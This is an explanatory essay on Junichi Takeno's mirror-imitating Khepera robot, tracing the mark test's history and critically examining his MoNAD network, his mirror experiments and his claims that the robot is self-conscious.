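# Takeno's mirror-imitation robot and the claims of machine self-consciousness made for it

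## Mirror tests and what they are supposed to show

In 2004 and 2005 Junichi Takeno and his group at Meiji University in Japan reported that a small wheeled robot, which imitated whatever moved in front of it, could tell its own reflection from another robot of the same type. Takeno presented the robot as conscious, and the press described it as self-aware. The claim relies on the mark test, which psychologists devised for apes and small children, although Takeno's procedure did not use a mark.

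### The mark test

Most animals that meet a mirror behave as if another animal stood behind the glass. Gordon Gallup, an American psychologist, wondered whether chimpanzees might learn otherwise if they had enough time, and in 1970 he published the experiment that researchers still treat as the standard. *Self-Recognition in Primates*, a fuller account from 1977, describes his method.

He caged wild-born, preadolescent chimpanzees separately and gave each a full-length mirror for ten days. There were four, according to *Simian Selves*, Shmuely's (2026) history of the test. At this stage the animals had no marks on them. At first they responded to the reflection as they would to a strange chimpanzee, by bobbing, calling and threatening. After the second or third day they began to direct their behavior at themselves, using the mirror to groom parts of the body they could not otherwise see,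 pick food from between their teeth, blow bubbles and make faces.

Gallup thought the chimpanzees had worked out whose reflection it was, but he worried that other researchers would dismiss this as his own impression, so he added a stricter test. After the last day, he anaesthetised each animal, took the mirror away, and painted red dye on the top of one eyebrow ridge and the upper half of the opposite ear. He had tried the dye on his own skin to make sure he couldn't smell or feel it. Once the chimpanzee woke, observers counted how often it touched the marks, which it could not see without the mirror. They needed this baseline because chimpanzees touch their faces anyway. When Gallup brought the mirror back, touches to the marked skin rose more than 25-fold, and some of the animals inspected or sniffed the fingers they had used.

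To check whether any chimpanzee would touch its own brow on seeing a face with a red one, Gallup anaesthetised and marked several comparable chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. They did not try to touch the marks and treated the reflection as another animal. He concluded that the chimpanzees given ten days with a mirror had learned to recognise themselves during that time. Macaques of three species showed no sign of recognising themselves, even after as long as 21 days with a mirror.

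A version for children, developed independently, appeared soon afterwards in Amsterdam's *Mirror self-image reactions before age two* (1972). The child's mother secretly put a spot of rouge beside the child's nose, and the observer watched what the child did at the mirror. Towards the end of their first year, infants mostly smile and babble at the reflection. According to *The Mirror Test* (Gallup, Anderson and Shillito), some begin to use the reflection to investigate the spot at around 18 months, and most do so by the age of two. Amsterdam's scoring was looser than Gallup's. *Robot in the mirror* (Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues, 2020) lists four responses that counted as recognition: touching the rouge, turning the head to look at the nose, pointing to oneself and naming oneself.

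These ages do not hold everywhere. When Broesch and colleagues revisited Amsterdam's finding in 2010, most of the Canadian and American children responded to the mark, but markedly fewer children from non-Western rural sites did. The children who did not respond probably still had a sense of self. A failure may reflect how familiar a child is with mirrors, or what the child thinks one should do about a mark.

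### From a touched mark to a self

The argument from these results to self-consciousness has two steps. The first is that an animal that touches the mark on its own face must take the reflection to be its own, which psychologists call mirror self-recognition. The second is that an animal that recognises itself must have a concept of itself, and so be conscious of itself. Most of the dispute is about the second step, but critics have also questioned the first.

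In 1994 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed that Gallup's chimpanzees had still been groggy from the anaesthetic during the count without a mirror. She suggested that they were livelier by the time the mirror came back, so they touched their faces more and hit the marks by chance. Heyes later replied to her critics that there was still no convincing evidence of self-recognition in any animal. Gallup and colleagues answer the anaesthetic argument with a 1997 experiment in which Daniel Povinelli's team also counted touches to the unmarked eyebrow and ear. An animal that was merely waking up should touch both sides equally, and more often as the drug wears off. The chimpanzees touched almost nothing but the marked side, mostly just after the mirror appeared, and soon lost interest. That pattern is hard to explain as recovery from the anaesthetic.

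The pigeon is a more awkward case, especially for anyone who wants to test a machine. In 1981 Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and the behaviourist B. F. Skinner used food to train three pigeons to peck at blue dots on their own bodies, and then to find dots on a wall behind them using a mirror. They then put a dot on each bird's breast and fitted a bib that hid it from direct view. The birds looked in the mirror and pecked at the right place. Skinner's group concluded that the behaviour was not evidence of a self-concept, since conditioning alone could produce it. Several teams failed to repeat the result, but two psychologists at Keio University, Uchino and Watanabe, eventually succeeded, according to Nautilus' *When Does a Consciousness Test Not Test for Consciousness?*.

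Gallup and colleagues compare the pigeons' training to teaching people the answers to an intelligence test. The experimenters had trained the response by which the test is scored, and the pigeons never went on to preen themselves at the mirror, as they should have if they had understood it. The chimpanzees had no such training, and they were already inspecting themselves before anyone marked them. This is a good defence of the chimpanzee result. But if a pass counts only when nobody has arranged for it, then a score alone is very weak evidence about a robot, whose builders arrange almost everything it does, and one has to look at how the robot got the score.

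Gallup argued that an animal that recognises itself in a mirror is self-conscious, because a creature with no identity of its own would have nothing to connect the image with. The animal must therefore have a self-concept before it sees the mirror. He also had some evidence from chimpanzees reared in isolation. According to an old idea in sociology, people form a self by seeing themselves as others see them, which suggests that an ape raised alone should do badly on the test. Wild-born chimpanzees touched their marks 13.5 times as often as the isolated ones, though Gallup conceded that isolation might simply have harmed the animals' ability to learn. He later held that self-recognition also goes with an ability to work out what others know, want and feel.

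Thomas Suddendorf, another psychologist, thinks that to pass the mirror test, an animal only needs to compare what it sees in the mirror with what it expects to look like, Nautilus reports. This would not require introspection. Others think even less is needed, and their explanation starts from movement.

### Finding oneself by moving

A shopper looks up at a row of security screens and cannot tell which of the small figures, filmed from above, is her. She waves, and identifies herself as the figure that waves at the same moment. She has used contingency, the match in timing and form between one's own movements and what one perceives, so she did not need to know what the top of her head looks like.

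Hoffmann and colleagues point out that an animal could conclude "it's me in the mirror" from timing alone, without any stored picture of its body. They draw on the psychologist Robert Mitchell, who described two ways self-recognition might arise. In the first, the animal can match the feel of its body to the sight of it, and it understands that mirrors copy what is in front of them. The second is closer to reasoning: this is my hand, my hand is attached to my body, the mirror shows whatever is attached to the hand, so the body in the mirror is mine. Neither requires the animal to reflect on its own mind.

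To pass the mark test, however, an animal must do more than detect contingency. After finding itself in the mirror, it must notice that something on its face does not belong there, work out where that spot is on its own head, and care enough to reach for it. A mirror test without a mark requires none of these further steps.

Recent work on the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish, shows how widely interpretations of a pass can differ. Researchers put a brown mark on the fish's throat, where it looks like a parasite, and watch whether the fish scrapes its throat after looking in a mirror. *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* (Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary, 2025) reports that 37 of 38 fish passed with brown marks and a mirror along a whole side of the tank. None of the ten fish with blue or green marks passed. *Rapid self-recognition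 ability in the cleaner fish* (Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on nine marked fish that had never seen a mirror. Six tried to scrape the mark off within two hours, but only after what the researchers call contingency testing, in which a fish lines itself up with its reflection and watches it.

Kohda, Hotta and colleagues at first left open the possibility that wrasse pass the mark test without being self-aware (*If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, 2019). The primatologist Frans de Waal was not sure that the fish's odd swimming was contingency testing (*Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, 2019). The Japanese team has since made stronger claims, mainly because of an experiment with photographs. Fish that had lived with a mirror attacked photographs of strangers but not of themselves, and they scraped their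 throats after seeing a picture of themselves with a mark painted on it. A photograph does not move when the fish moves, so the fish cannot rely on contingency while looking at it. Kohda and colleagues conclude that the wrasse has a mental image of its own face, and they count this as private self-awareness, which is awareness of one's inner states and not just of one's visible body.

Morin (2023), in *Self-awareness in fish?*, objects that some mechanism nobody has yet thought of might explain the fish's responses to photographs, and that even a mental image of one's face would be a tiny part of private self-awareness. A less mysterious explanation is also possible, because the fish reacted to marks in their own photographs only if they had already lived with a mirror. They could have learned from the mirror which face moves when they move, and then remembered that face. That would be impressive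 for a fish, but it would show only that the fish can remember a face, not that it thinks about itself.

### Four things a pass might show

Khvatov (2026), in *The modal-modular model of animal self-representation*, collects five complaints about the mirror test. It favours animals that rely on sight. It favours animals that can reach the mark. An animal may understand the reflection and not care about the mark. Upright mirrors hardly occur in nature. And researchers read a result about one visual skill as a verdict on self-awareness in general. The first four are mostly reasons why a capable animal might fail. They matter little for a robot whose builders have fitted it with sensors and a task to suit the mirror. The complaint about over-reading a result applies to the robot in full, because a pass is compatible with at least four different things being true of whoever passes:

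1. It detects that a movement it perceives matches a movement of its own.
2. It has a model of its body, that is, stored information about the body's shape, position or appearance which it uses in acting.
3. It has a concept of itself as an individual, which it can think about and describe.
4. It has subjective experience.

Detecting a match requires the least sophistication. *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, a paper on how conscious lives might differ between species, points out that any complex animal that moves must distinguish the sensory changes it causes from those the world causes. Very simple machines can also detect a match, and some pass mirror tests by doing so.

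A model of the body is more than a match between motor commands and sensor readings, and the mark test plausibly requires some awareness of one's body as a lasting object, as *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* also suggests. But using a body model doesn't require reflection. People duck under low beams without thinking about their height. Khvatov places this kind of body representation at the lowest of three levels of self-representation and reserves the word self-consciousness for the highest, where an individual can question, evaluate and interpret itself. Gallup claimed that chimpanzees have at least the beginnings of a self-concept. A robot that compares its motor commands with its sensor readings may have neither a self-concept nor a body model.

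Subjective experience is a separate matter. Philosophers distinguish two senses of the word "conscious". A system has access consciousness when information is available to it for reasoning, report and the control of action. It has phenomenal consciousness when it has subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. A person with toothache has both. She can tell the dentist which tooth it is and decide to chew on the other side, which is access consciousness, and she feels the pain, which is phenomenal consciousness. Another creature, or a machine, might have one without the other.

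Behaviour at a mirror is evidence about access, meaning what information is available to guide action. A chimpanzee that reaches for a red mark on its brow is plainly using information about its own face to guide its hand. This does not show whether the chimpanzee has any subjective experience of seeing the mark. Gallup admitted that nobody can experience another organism's experience and that one can only infer it. For an ape, that inference can draw on a brain and an ancestry much like ours. A wheeled robot has neither, so anyone who calls it phenomenally conscious needs support from something other than the mirror test. In *Can a robot pass the mirror test?*, a blogger at Conscious Robots accepted that Takeno's robots were in some way passing a mirror test but was reluctant to call them self-conscious, and credited them only with "a-consciousness" (access consciousness) of the image they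 recognised.

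## The theory and the neural network, 2003–2004

Takeno, an engineer born in Tokyo, became interested in consciousness through his work on robot vision. In Meiji University's *The world has started paying attention to robots with human consciousness* (2018), he recalled starting in robotics around 1980, when microcomputers had become small enough for a desk, and developing cameras to serve as a robot's eyes. The robots got around obstacles, but he wondered whether they saw them. He could not answer without knowing what it means for a person to see something, so he began to think about building a robot with human consciousness. By his own account, other people ignored or condemned the work. In June 2002 he applied for a Japanese patent on a way to make a robot conscious, and the following year he and Keita Inaba, also at Meiji, presented the theory at a conference.

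### The definition and where it came from

The theory rests on the claim that consistency of cognition and behaviour generates consciousness. Takeno explained in *The Self-Aware Robot* (2006), a booklet for beginners, that cognition here means understanding. In the theory, the function of consciousness is to keep information about how to behave consistent with information about how to understand that behaviour. A woman who waves, for instance, has to send the right commands to her arm and also understand that she is waving.

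Takeno's papers relate consciousness to the consistency of cognition and behaviour in different ways. Inaba and Takeno, in *Consistency between Cognition and Behavior Creates Consciousness*, defined consciousness as this consistency. Suzuki, Inaba and Takeno (2005), in *Conscious Robot That Distinguishes Between Self and Others and Implements Imitation Behavior*, wrote that consistency generates consciousness, and that this explains almost everything people do consciously. Takeno (2008), in *A Robot Succeeds in 100% Mirror Image Cognition*, called it the origin of consciousness. Under the first definition, any machine with that consistency is conscious, and no experiment could show otherwise. But if consistency produces consciousness, evidence that the robot has the consistency is not enough, and its consciousness still has to be shown.

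In 2008 Takeno listed what he had drawn on. He took from the philosopher Edmund Husserl the idea that people can be aware that they are aware, and from Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who wrote about perception and the body, the idea that consciousness is inseparable from bodily response. He cited a 1977 study in which the psychologists Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that newborns imitate facial and hand gestures. He also cited the psychologist Merlin Donald, who places imitation at an early stage in the evolution of the human mind, and the discovery of mirror neurons, cells in a monkey's brain that fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it.

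Inaba and Takeno relied mainly on Donald's work and on mirror neurons. They wrote that spoken language is probably no more than 500,000 years old, but that human ancestors were already hunting in groups 1.5 million years ago and so presumably communicated by imitation. An imitator has to tell its own actions from those of others and match the two. Inaba and Takeno concluded from this that human self-consciousness grew out of learning by imitation.

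That may be right, but mirror neurons are weaker evidence for it than supposed. Researchers discovered these cells in macaques, which failed Gallup's mark test. An animal can evidently have cells that link seeing an action to performing it and still not recognise its reflection.

Inaba and Takeno also proposed an answer to the problem of subjective experience. They suggested that the feeling of seeing red is itself a behaviour or the memory of one, and that the problem is soluble because behaviour is subjective. But anyone can observe a robot's behaviour from outside, and calling experience a behaviour does not explain why the robot would experience anything.

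### One module, step by step

Takeno turned the definition into a neural network, the Module of Nerves for Advanced Dynamics, or MoNAD. The name recalls the monads of Leibniz, whom Takeno credited with an early attempt to treat body and mind together. In *Professor Jun’ichi Takeno* (2017), an interview published by the Russian university MEPhI, he called the module an analogue of a single human thought.

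It is a recurrent neural network, which means that it feeds some of its outputs back in as inputs at the next time step. Takeno's diagram has two such loops, one for the body and one for representations, which cross in a common group of neurons. Two papers from 2010 describe the parts more fully, though for a later robot: Komatsu and Takeno's *Research and Development of Conscious Robot* and Akimoto and Takeno's *A Study of a Conscious Robot*. Their account fits the earlier diagram. The parts are:

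- S, the input from the sensors.
- M, the output to the motors, and M′, the same signal one step later, which comes back to the module as information about what its own body is doing.
- RL, the recognition output, a string of bits that labels what the robot and its partner are doing now.
- BL, the behaviour input, a label for what the robot will do next. The module copies RL into BL unless a higher module puts something else there.
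- K, the shared layer, where recognition and action use the same neurons.

Komatsu and Takeno regard the shared layer as the core of the module, because information about cognition and information about behaviour meet there. Five equations can express how the module updates itself. They are a reconstruction from the published diagrams and descriptions:

```
M′(t) = M(t − 1)
BL(t) = RL(t − 1), unless a higher module supplies another value
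K(t)  = f[ A·S(t) + B·M′(t) + C·BL(t) ]
RL(t) = f[ D·K(t) ]
M(t)  = f[ E·K(t) ]
```

Here t counts the time steps, A to E are sets of connection strengths that training adjusts, and f is a function that maps each neuron's total input into a fixed range. Akimoto and Takeno describe in words the inputs to RL and M. The single layer K is the simplest reading of the diagrams, but the real networks may have had more layers on either side of it.

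When a stationary partner starts rolling toward the stationary robot, the robot's infrared sensors pick up a stronger reflection, so S(t) indicates that the gap is shrinking. The gap would also shrink if the robot drove forward, but M′(t) contains the robot's last motor command, "stop", so the partner must be the one moving. BL(t) still holds the old label, "self stopped, other stopped". From these three inputs, a trained module produces a new label, "self stopped, other forward", and a motor command that imitates the partner, "forward".

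At the next step the robot is moving too. M′(t + 1) is "forward", BL(t + 1) holds the label copied from RL(t), and the gap is closing faster. The new label is "self forward, other forward". The robot has copied its partner one step late, whereas in front of a mirror there would be almost no delay, because the reflection starts moving when the robot does.

### Training

A MoNAD learns these labels from a programmer. Takeno's group used supervised learning, in which the programmer supplies example inputs with the correct output for each, and a procedure adjusts the connections to reduce the error. Inaba and Takeno used backpropagation, a standard procedure that works backwards from the output error to calculate how much to change each connection.

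In their early tests, they simulated logic problems to prepare for work with a robot. The cognition network and the behaviour network each had three inputs, three outputs and a middle layer whose size they did not give. The output layer of the cognition network was also the input layer of the behaviour network. Each network had to learn an operation on three bits, such as NOT, which turns every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. Training stopped when the error fell below 0.01.

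A single network took 750 training rounds to learn the operation XOR and 139 to learn NOT. A joined pair that learned XOR first and NOT second also took 750 rounds, and a pair with the order reversed took 427. Inaba and Takeno concluded that joining cognition to behaviour does not slow learning and can speed it up. They then fed the output of the behaviour network back into the cognition network. When the feedback started early in training, the networks had still not learned their tasks after 1,000 rounds. When it started later, after the error had become smaller, learning took 163 rounds, against 171 without feedback.

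Each of these figures seems to come from a single run, and training times for small networks can vary a lot with the starting values of the connections, so a difference of eight rounds means very little. The tests also use "cognition" and "behaviour" as names for two logic problems, so learning them together quickly has no bearing on whether the combined network is conscious.

Takeno's 2008 account gives no layer sizes, training data or learning rule for the network that went into the robot. *Learning Efficiency of Consciousness System for Robot Using Artificial Neural Network* (2014), by Shoubaky and Sharari, two engineers in Jordan, describes a nearly identical module for the same type of robot. They used backpropagation to train their imitation module on 27 patterns, which took about 900 rounds. Their robot had three behaviours: advance, stop and retreat. Three inputs with three possible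 values each give exactly 27 combinations. If Takeno's imitation module was similar, a programmer had probably worked out the right response to every situation the robot could meet, and the network only had to store those responses.

### The first robot

The group put three MoNADs into a Khepera II, a small commercial wheeled robot. According to Takeno, the imitation module interpreted the partner's behaviour and drove the motors to copy it. The distance module made the robot back away when the partner was too close and advance when it was too far away. Above these two, the settlement module restricted what they did, presumably through their BL inputs. Some such arrangement was necessary because two robots that copied each other's advance would collide.

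Takeno called the three modules a simple reasoning system, a simple feelings system and a simple association system. The word "feelings" overstates what was a rule about keeping distance, and the group later built separate modules for pain, solitude and pleasantness. He said the settlement module is not a homunculus, a little person in the head who makes the real decisions, because its behaviour depends on information from the modules below it. That is a fair point, but it is equally true of most layered control programs.

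The robot used a further component, the LED controller, to judge whether its partner was itself or another. The controller compared the label for the robot's own behaviour with the label for the partner's, and lit a blue light when the two agreed. The robot recorded the coincidence rate, the share of the time that the labels agreed. When the rate passed a threshold, the program classified the partner as the self.

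Inaba and Takeno had already suggested the principle, conjecturing that people take a movement for their own when it differs little from what they are doing, and for someone else's when it differs widely. This cue is called contingency, and the shopper uses it to find herself on the security screens.

The LED controller makes an ordinary comparison and keeps a running score. If an engineer replaced all three MoNADs with handwritten rules that produced the same labels, the controller would produce the same result. Takeno does not describe any way in which this result changed what the robot did next. In terms of access consciousness, the result was available for a very limited kind of report, a light and a recorded number, but apparently not for controlling action.

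Imitation also makes the verdict harder to interpret. The better the robot copies its partner, the more the partner's behaviour resembles its own. A robot that imitates well can therefore tell its reflection from another robot only by the delays and mistakes that occur when it copies the other robot.

### Would an ordinary controller be conscious?

Many machines that nobody calls conscious keep what they register consistent with what they do. A car's cruise control measures the speed and adjusts the throttle until it matches the chosen speed. Takeno could reply that cruise control lacks distinctive features of a MoNAD, such as feedback about its own last action and a memory of what it last recognised, but engineers have designed controllers with both since the 1960s. An autopilot of this type uses the current sensor readings, its last command and its previous estimate of the aircraft's position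 and speed to calculate a new estimate and a new command. The estimate corresponds to RL and the command to M, and the three inputs are of the same kinds as the MoNAD's.

Unlike the autopilot, a MoNAD learns its connections from examples and uses one layer of neurons for both recognition and action. It is hard to see why either feature would make a control system conscious. There would be more reason to think the shared layer matters if an otherwise identical robot with separate layers could not pick out its reflection.

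Takeno distinguished his approach from what he called the engineering-based approach. He argued that a robot can recognise the members of a family and their smiles without using the human functions of consciousness, and that building one therefore explains nothing about those functions. This is reasonable, but his distinction depends on what the builders were trying to model, so two machines that performed the same computations could be classified differently.

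Akimoto and Takeno later defined consistency in measurable terms, in an experiment with a robot that named colours. RL and BL each had five bits, three for the colour and two for the robot's behaviour. The robot recalculated until the error between RL and BL fell below 0.0002. This took three or four cycles for red, green and blue, which the robot had learned, and five to ten for black, which it had not.

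BL is normally a copy of the previous RL, so the error between them measures how much the label has changed since the last step. Consistency in this sense means that the network has settled.

The definition also fits poorly with some people who are plainly conscious. A woman who dreams that she is running has vivid experiences while her legs stay still. Takeno's remark that thinking is identical to behaving might cover her case, because her dream would then count as behaviour. But if every mental process is a behaviour, cognition is one too, and it is no longer clear which two things the definition requires to be consistent.

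Akimoto and Takeno's explanation of phantom pain, which some people feel in a limb they have lost, raises a similar difficulty. They proposed that the pain occurs when the consistency of cognition and behaviour breaks down. But someone in pain is conscious, so if this proposal is right, people can be conscious without the consistency that is supposed to generate consciousness. Perhaps only one part of the mind loses its consistency while the others keep theirs, but then the theory needs a rule for how much consistency is enough for consciousness.

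### A definition that fits because of how Takeno made it

In 2008 Takeno wrote that the MoNAD can explain many phenomena of human consciousness. He called this a natural outcome, because he had derived his definition from what was already known about those phenomena. He seems to have meant this as support for the theory, but it makes the argument circular.

Takeno read that consciousness involves awareness of one's own activity, a body and imitation, and he then designed a module that receives its own motor signals, sits in a robot and imitates. He also required that the robot's programs be able to describe known facts about consciousness, including self-awareness and consciousness of others. Starting from known facts is reasonable, since any theory of consciousness has to fit them, but the same facts can't then be used as evidence for the theory. Finding these features in the robot confirms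 that he built what he intended, but not that the features make anything conscious.

The reasoning behind the name "conscious robot" is similarly circular. Takeno wrote that his group used it because the robot had achieved mirror image cognition, his term for a robot judging its mirror image to be itself. But he also held that a robot built with the engineering-based approach could not explain human consciousness, even if it appeared to pass a mirror test. The robot is therefore called conscious because of a mirror result whose significance depends on the robot having a conscious system.

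Takeno defended his method by arguing that if scientists always put off defining consciousness, they will never take the first step towards understanding it. In his 2006 booklet he appealed to Husserl's phenomenology, which he understood as a method in which a researcher begins with a subjective hypothesis, checks it against phenomena, and revises it until more people agree.

This is a good reason to propose a definition before all the facts are known. But a check is only useful if the hypothesis might fail it. A better test would be to predict something about people that Takeno had not used in forming the definition, for instance that a certain kind of brain damage leaves patients able to imitate but unable to recognise themselves in a mirror. He offered some new hypotheses in 2008, including one about when people will accept an artificial limb as their own, but a robot that imitates its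 reflection cannot be used to test them.

### Symbol grounding and binding

Takeno also claimed that the MoNAD can solve two well-known problems about minds. The first is the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. The problem is how a symbol could have a meaning for the system that uses it, and not just for the people who read its output. A computer can manipulate the word "apple" according to rules without the word meaning anything to it, and definitions don't help if they consist of more words.

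Takeno argued that the MoNAD solves the symbol grounding problem because it can learn the relation between an environment and a symbol. The claim has some merit, since the robot's label for "forward" depends on what its sensors detect and helps determine what its motors do. This gives the label a connection to the world that a word in a dictionary lacks. Harnad himself thought that neural networks might learn such connections.

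But the MoNAD learned only a handful of labels, and its programmers chose the categories and supplied the correct answers. It could not combine the labels to describe anything new, as a child can combine "big" and "dog". A reliable link between a sensor pattern and a string of bits does not settle the original question of whether "forward" meant anything to the robot.

The second is the binding problem, which asks how the brain keeps track of which features belong together. The brain processes colour, shape and movement partly in different places, yet a person who looks at a red ball and a blue cup sees two whole objects without mixing up their colours. Takeno proposed that the MoNAD solves this by cycling between cognition and behaviour, but he did not explain how cycling would keep the features of two objects apart.

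The first robot was not a real test of this. It detected its partner by infrared and dealt with one partner at a time, so it had no colours and shapes to sort between objects. The closest it came to binding was attaching one movement to the self and another to the partner. The designers labelled the two separately, which avoids the problem by fixing in advance where each piece of information goes.

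The summary of Takeno's later book, *Creation of a Conscious Robot*, connects the binding problem with the broader problem that computers lack well-defined functions for taking in different kinds of sensory information, such as sight, hearing and smell. A robot that follows its partner by infrared alone does not test this broader problem either.

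## The first mirror experiments, 2004–2005

Inaba and Takeno originally planned to test their theory with a kind of conversation. Several Khepera robots would signal to each other with rows of lights, and one would also signal to its own reflection. The experimenters would see whether that robot could tell the reflection from the other robots. Inaba and Takeno hoped this would do for consciousness what the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, had done for artificial intelligence. The experiment the group later reported was simpler. The robots had no language, and the one being tested could rely only on its partner's movements. Takeno dates the success to 1 September 2004, and the group presented it at a conference in Finland the following June.

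### What the robot could perceive

The Khepera II is a round, two-wheeled robot about 7 cm across. According to the *Khepera2 User Manual* (2002) from K-Team, its Swiss manufacturer, it has eight sensors around its body that emit infrared light and measure how much comes back. To correct for background infrared, each sensor also takes a reading with its emitter off and subtracts that from the reading with the emitter on. It produces a new value every 20 milliseconds. K-Team mainly intended the sensors for detecting obstacles. Its sample tests go up to 10 cm with white paper and 7 cm with a second Khepera, which suggests that a partner had to be very close for the robot to detect it.

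The robot detected its partner only as a few sensor readings that rose when something came nearer. These readings contained very little information about shape, and they also depended on the object's colour and material and on the surrounding light, so a dark object nearby and a pale one further away could give the same reading. The robot therefore had to judge its partner's movements from changes in the readings, while taking its own wheels' movement into account. It had only three movements to tell apart, since the robots moved forward, stopped or backed up, according to Staedter's Discovery News article *Robot Demonstrates Self Awareness* (2005).

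The robot had no picture of its own appearance, and could hardly have used one with these sensors. Takeno left the picture out deliberately. He argued that nobody has ever seen their own face directly, so a robot used to explain how people recognise themselves should not start with complete information about itself. This is a good rule because it prevents the programmer from giving the robot a picture of itself and telling it to look for a match.

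He also thought an explanation should cover how children come to recognise their reflection. The experiments do not address this. Takeno does not describe the robot failing at first and then learning to succeed.

The mirror reflected 98% of the infrared light that reached it, while Takeno put the usual figure for a household mirror at 85%.

### Four partners

A reflection always does what the robot does, but a close match does not prove that the partner is a reflection. Takeno, Inaba and Suzuki (2005), in *Experiments and examination of mirror image cognition using a small robot*, mentioned two other possibilities. The partner might be another individual that is copying the robot on purpose, or it might be making the same movements by coincidence. To rule these out, they wanted to compare the robot's behaviour with four partners:

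1. **The mirror image.** The self robot, which is the robot under test, imitated its own reflection.
2. **The other robot.** A second Khepera ran its own copy of the conscious system, and the two robots imitated each other. If the reflection matched the self robot better than this partner did, deliberate copying would not explain the match.
3. **The controlled robot.** The self robot sent its movement commands to a second Khepera through a cable, and a simple program carried them out. Takeno later compared this partner to a person's hands and feet. It tests whether a separate body that merely obeys the self robot would match it as well as a reflection does.
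4. **The random robot.** The self robot imitated a partner that moved at random, which shows how much agreement to expect from coincidence.

These comparisons are sensible, and the one with the controlled robot is clever because it distinguishes a robot that the first robot commands from the first robot's own reflection. The argument against deliberate copying is weaker because it rules out only an imitator as slow and error-prone as this Khepera.

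### How the robot kept score

Lights on the robot showed what it was registering. According to Staedter, two red lights came on for behaviour it considered its own and two green ones for behaviour it attributed to the other robot. The blue light flashed when it was both recognising and imitating its partner's behaviour. The coincidence rate, which the program worked out from its labels for the two behaviours, is:

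```
coincidence rate = (steps on which the labels agree) / (all steps)
```

Here is an invented run of ten steps:

| Step | Robot's own movement | Partner's movement, as the robot perceives it | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | forward | forward | yes |
| 2 | forward | forward | yes |
| 3 | stop | forward | no |
| 4 | back | back | yes |
| 5 | back | back | yes |
| 6 | stop | back | no |
| 7 | forward | forward | yes |
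| 8 | forward | forward | yes |
| 9 | back | forward | no |
| 10 | stop | stop | yes |

The labels agree on seven steps out of ten, so the coincidence rate is 70%. All three mismatches come just after the robot changes what it is doing, when its perception of the partner is still one step out of date.

Suppose instead that the partner copies every movement correctly but one step late. If both robots start from a standstill and the self robot makes the same movements as in the table, the labels agree only on steps 2, 5 and 8, and the rate falls to 30%. The labels disagree exactly when the self robot changes its movement, so the rate is 50% if it changes on every second step and 90% if it changes on every tenth.

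The rate therefore depends on how often the robot changes its movement as well as on who its partner is. Takeno does not report how often it did so with any of the partners, though this could greatly affect the rate in front of the mirror. Because the reflection already matches the robot's movement, a robot imitating it would presumably carry on in one direction until the distance module made it turn back. Long stretches of the same movement would raise the rate by themselves.

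### The results and the missing figure

In his 2008 account, Takeno gives a coincidence rate of about 70% for the mirror image, 60% for the controlled robot and 50% for the other robot. He adds that the three values varied but never crossed.

He leaves the random robot out of the 2008 account. The abstract of the 2005 paper lists it as one of the four conditions but gives no results. Conscious Robots, in a summary of the paper, describes the random robot and mentions the 70%, but not how well the random robot did. Its score may be in the full conference paper or in *New Architecture of Robot Consciousness and the Robot Mind*, a 50-page chapter on the robot in Takeno's later book. The omission from the 2008 account is still odd, because without that score a reader cannot tell how far 50% is above coincidence.

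Staedter also wrote in her press account that the blue light came on less often in front of the mirror than in other experiments, but if it came on whenever the labels agreed, as Takeno says, it should have come on most often there. Staedter may have misunderstood, or she may have been comparing the mirror with earlier experiments on imitation. Takeno's paper is the better source for his own results, but he does not explain the discrepancy, even though he cites the article.

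A reflection makes the same movement as the robot at every moment, so a robot that perceived both correctly would score 100%. This robot scored 70%, and the missing 30 points measure its own mistakes. Takeno attributes them to the imperfect mirror and to disturbances to the infrared sensors. The mirror lost only 2% of the light, so it is unlikely to have caused much of the error. Noisy or slow sensing is a better explanation.

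If the robot misread its own reflection that often, it presumably misread the other partners too. The coincidence rate cannot distinguish these mistakes from real differences in movement, because the robot's program supplies both labels. A mistake could even raise a partner's score, if the robot detected a matching movement that had not happened. Filming the robots from above and comparing their actual movements with the labels would have shown which labels were wrong, but Takeno does not report such a check.

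### Why the mirror came first

Takeno explains the order of the results by what he calls the complexity of each partner. The reflection is the simplest because it has the same body as the self robot and differs only because of the imperfect mirror and disturbances to the sensors. The controlled robot is a separate machine with slightly different motors and sensors. Its wheels also meet different friction on the floor, and it runs an extra program to carry out the commands. The other robot has the same physical differences but runs the whole conscious system, a more complex program.

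Some of this is plausible, since two robots of the same model do not move identically and friction could easily make one lag behind the other. But Takeno lists the ways in which the partners differ without measuring complexity, and the same list could have explained other results. If the controlled robot had scored higher than the mirror, for example, the explanation could have been the mirror's imperfect reflection, which he also counts as a source of complexity.

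Timing explains the order more simply. The reflection responds with no delay. The controlled robot has to receive a command and start its motors, and the other robot also has to notice what its partner is doing and work out a response. Komatsu and Takeno later found, with a different type of robot, that delaying the signal in the cable cut the controlled robot's rate from about 76% to about 36%, below the 49% for a robot with its own conscious system. The delayed robot was still running the simpler program, so complexity does not explain why it came last.

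The two real partners could also have scored lower partly because their infrared interfered with the self robot's sensor readings. K-Team advises against using strong infrared sources near a Khepera because they can confuse its sensors. When two Kheperas face each other, each receives infrared from the other, whereas a Khepera alone with a mirror receives only its own. Subtracting the background light removes a steady glow, but it may not remove pulses from another robot that arrive during one reading and not the next.

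### How much agreement would chance produce?

If each robot chose among three movements at random, with equal probability, they would agree a third of the time. On that assumption, all three of Takeno's results are above chance. However, the robots may well have favoured one movement over the others, and that would raise the chance level. For two robots that move independently, it is:

```
chance = (F₁ × F₂) + (S₁ × S₂) + (B₁ × B₂)
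```

F, S and B are the shares of time that each robot spends going forward, stopping and backing up. If both robots spend two-thirds of their time going forward and a sixth each on stopping and backing up, the chance level is 4/9 + 1/36 + 1/36, or 50%. Two robots moving independently would then score as well as Takeno's two robots did when imitating each other.

A common way to allow for this is to ask how much of the possible improvement over chance a result achieves:

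```
corrected agreement = (rate − chance) / (1 − chance)
```

If chance is a third, Takeno's three results, corrected for chance, become 55%, 40% and 25%. If chance is a half, they become 40%, 20% and 0%. The mirror scores highest in both cases, but in the second there is no sign that the other robot was imitating at all. Takeno does not say how much time the robots spent on each movement, so the 2008 figures do not show which case is closer to the truth. The random robot would have helped to settle this, especially if it had used the same mix of movements as the other partners.

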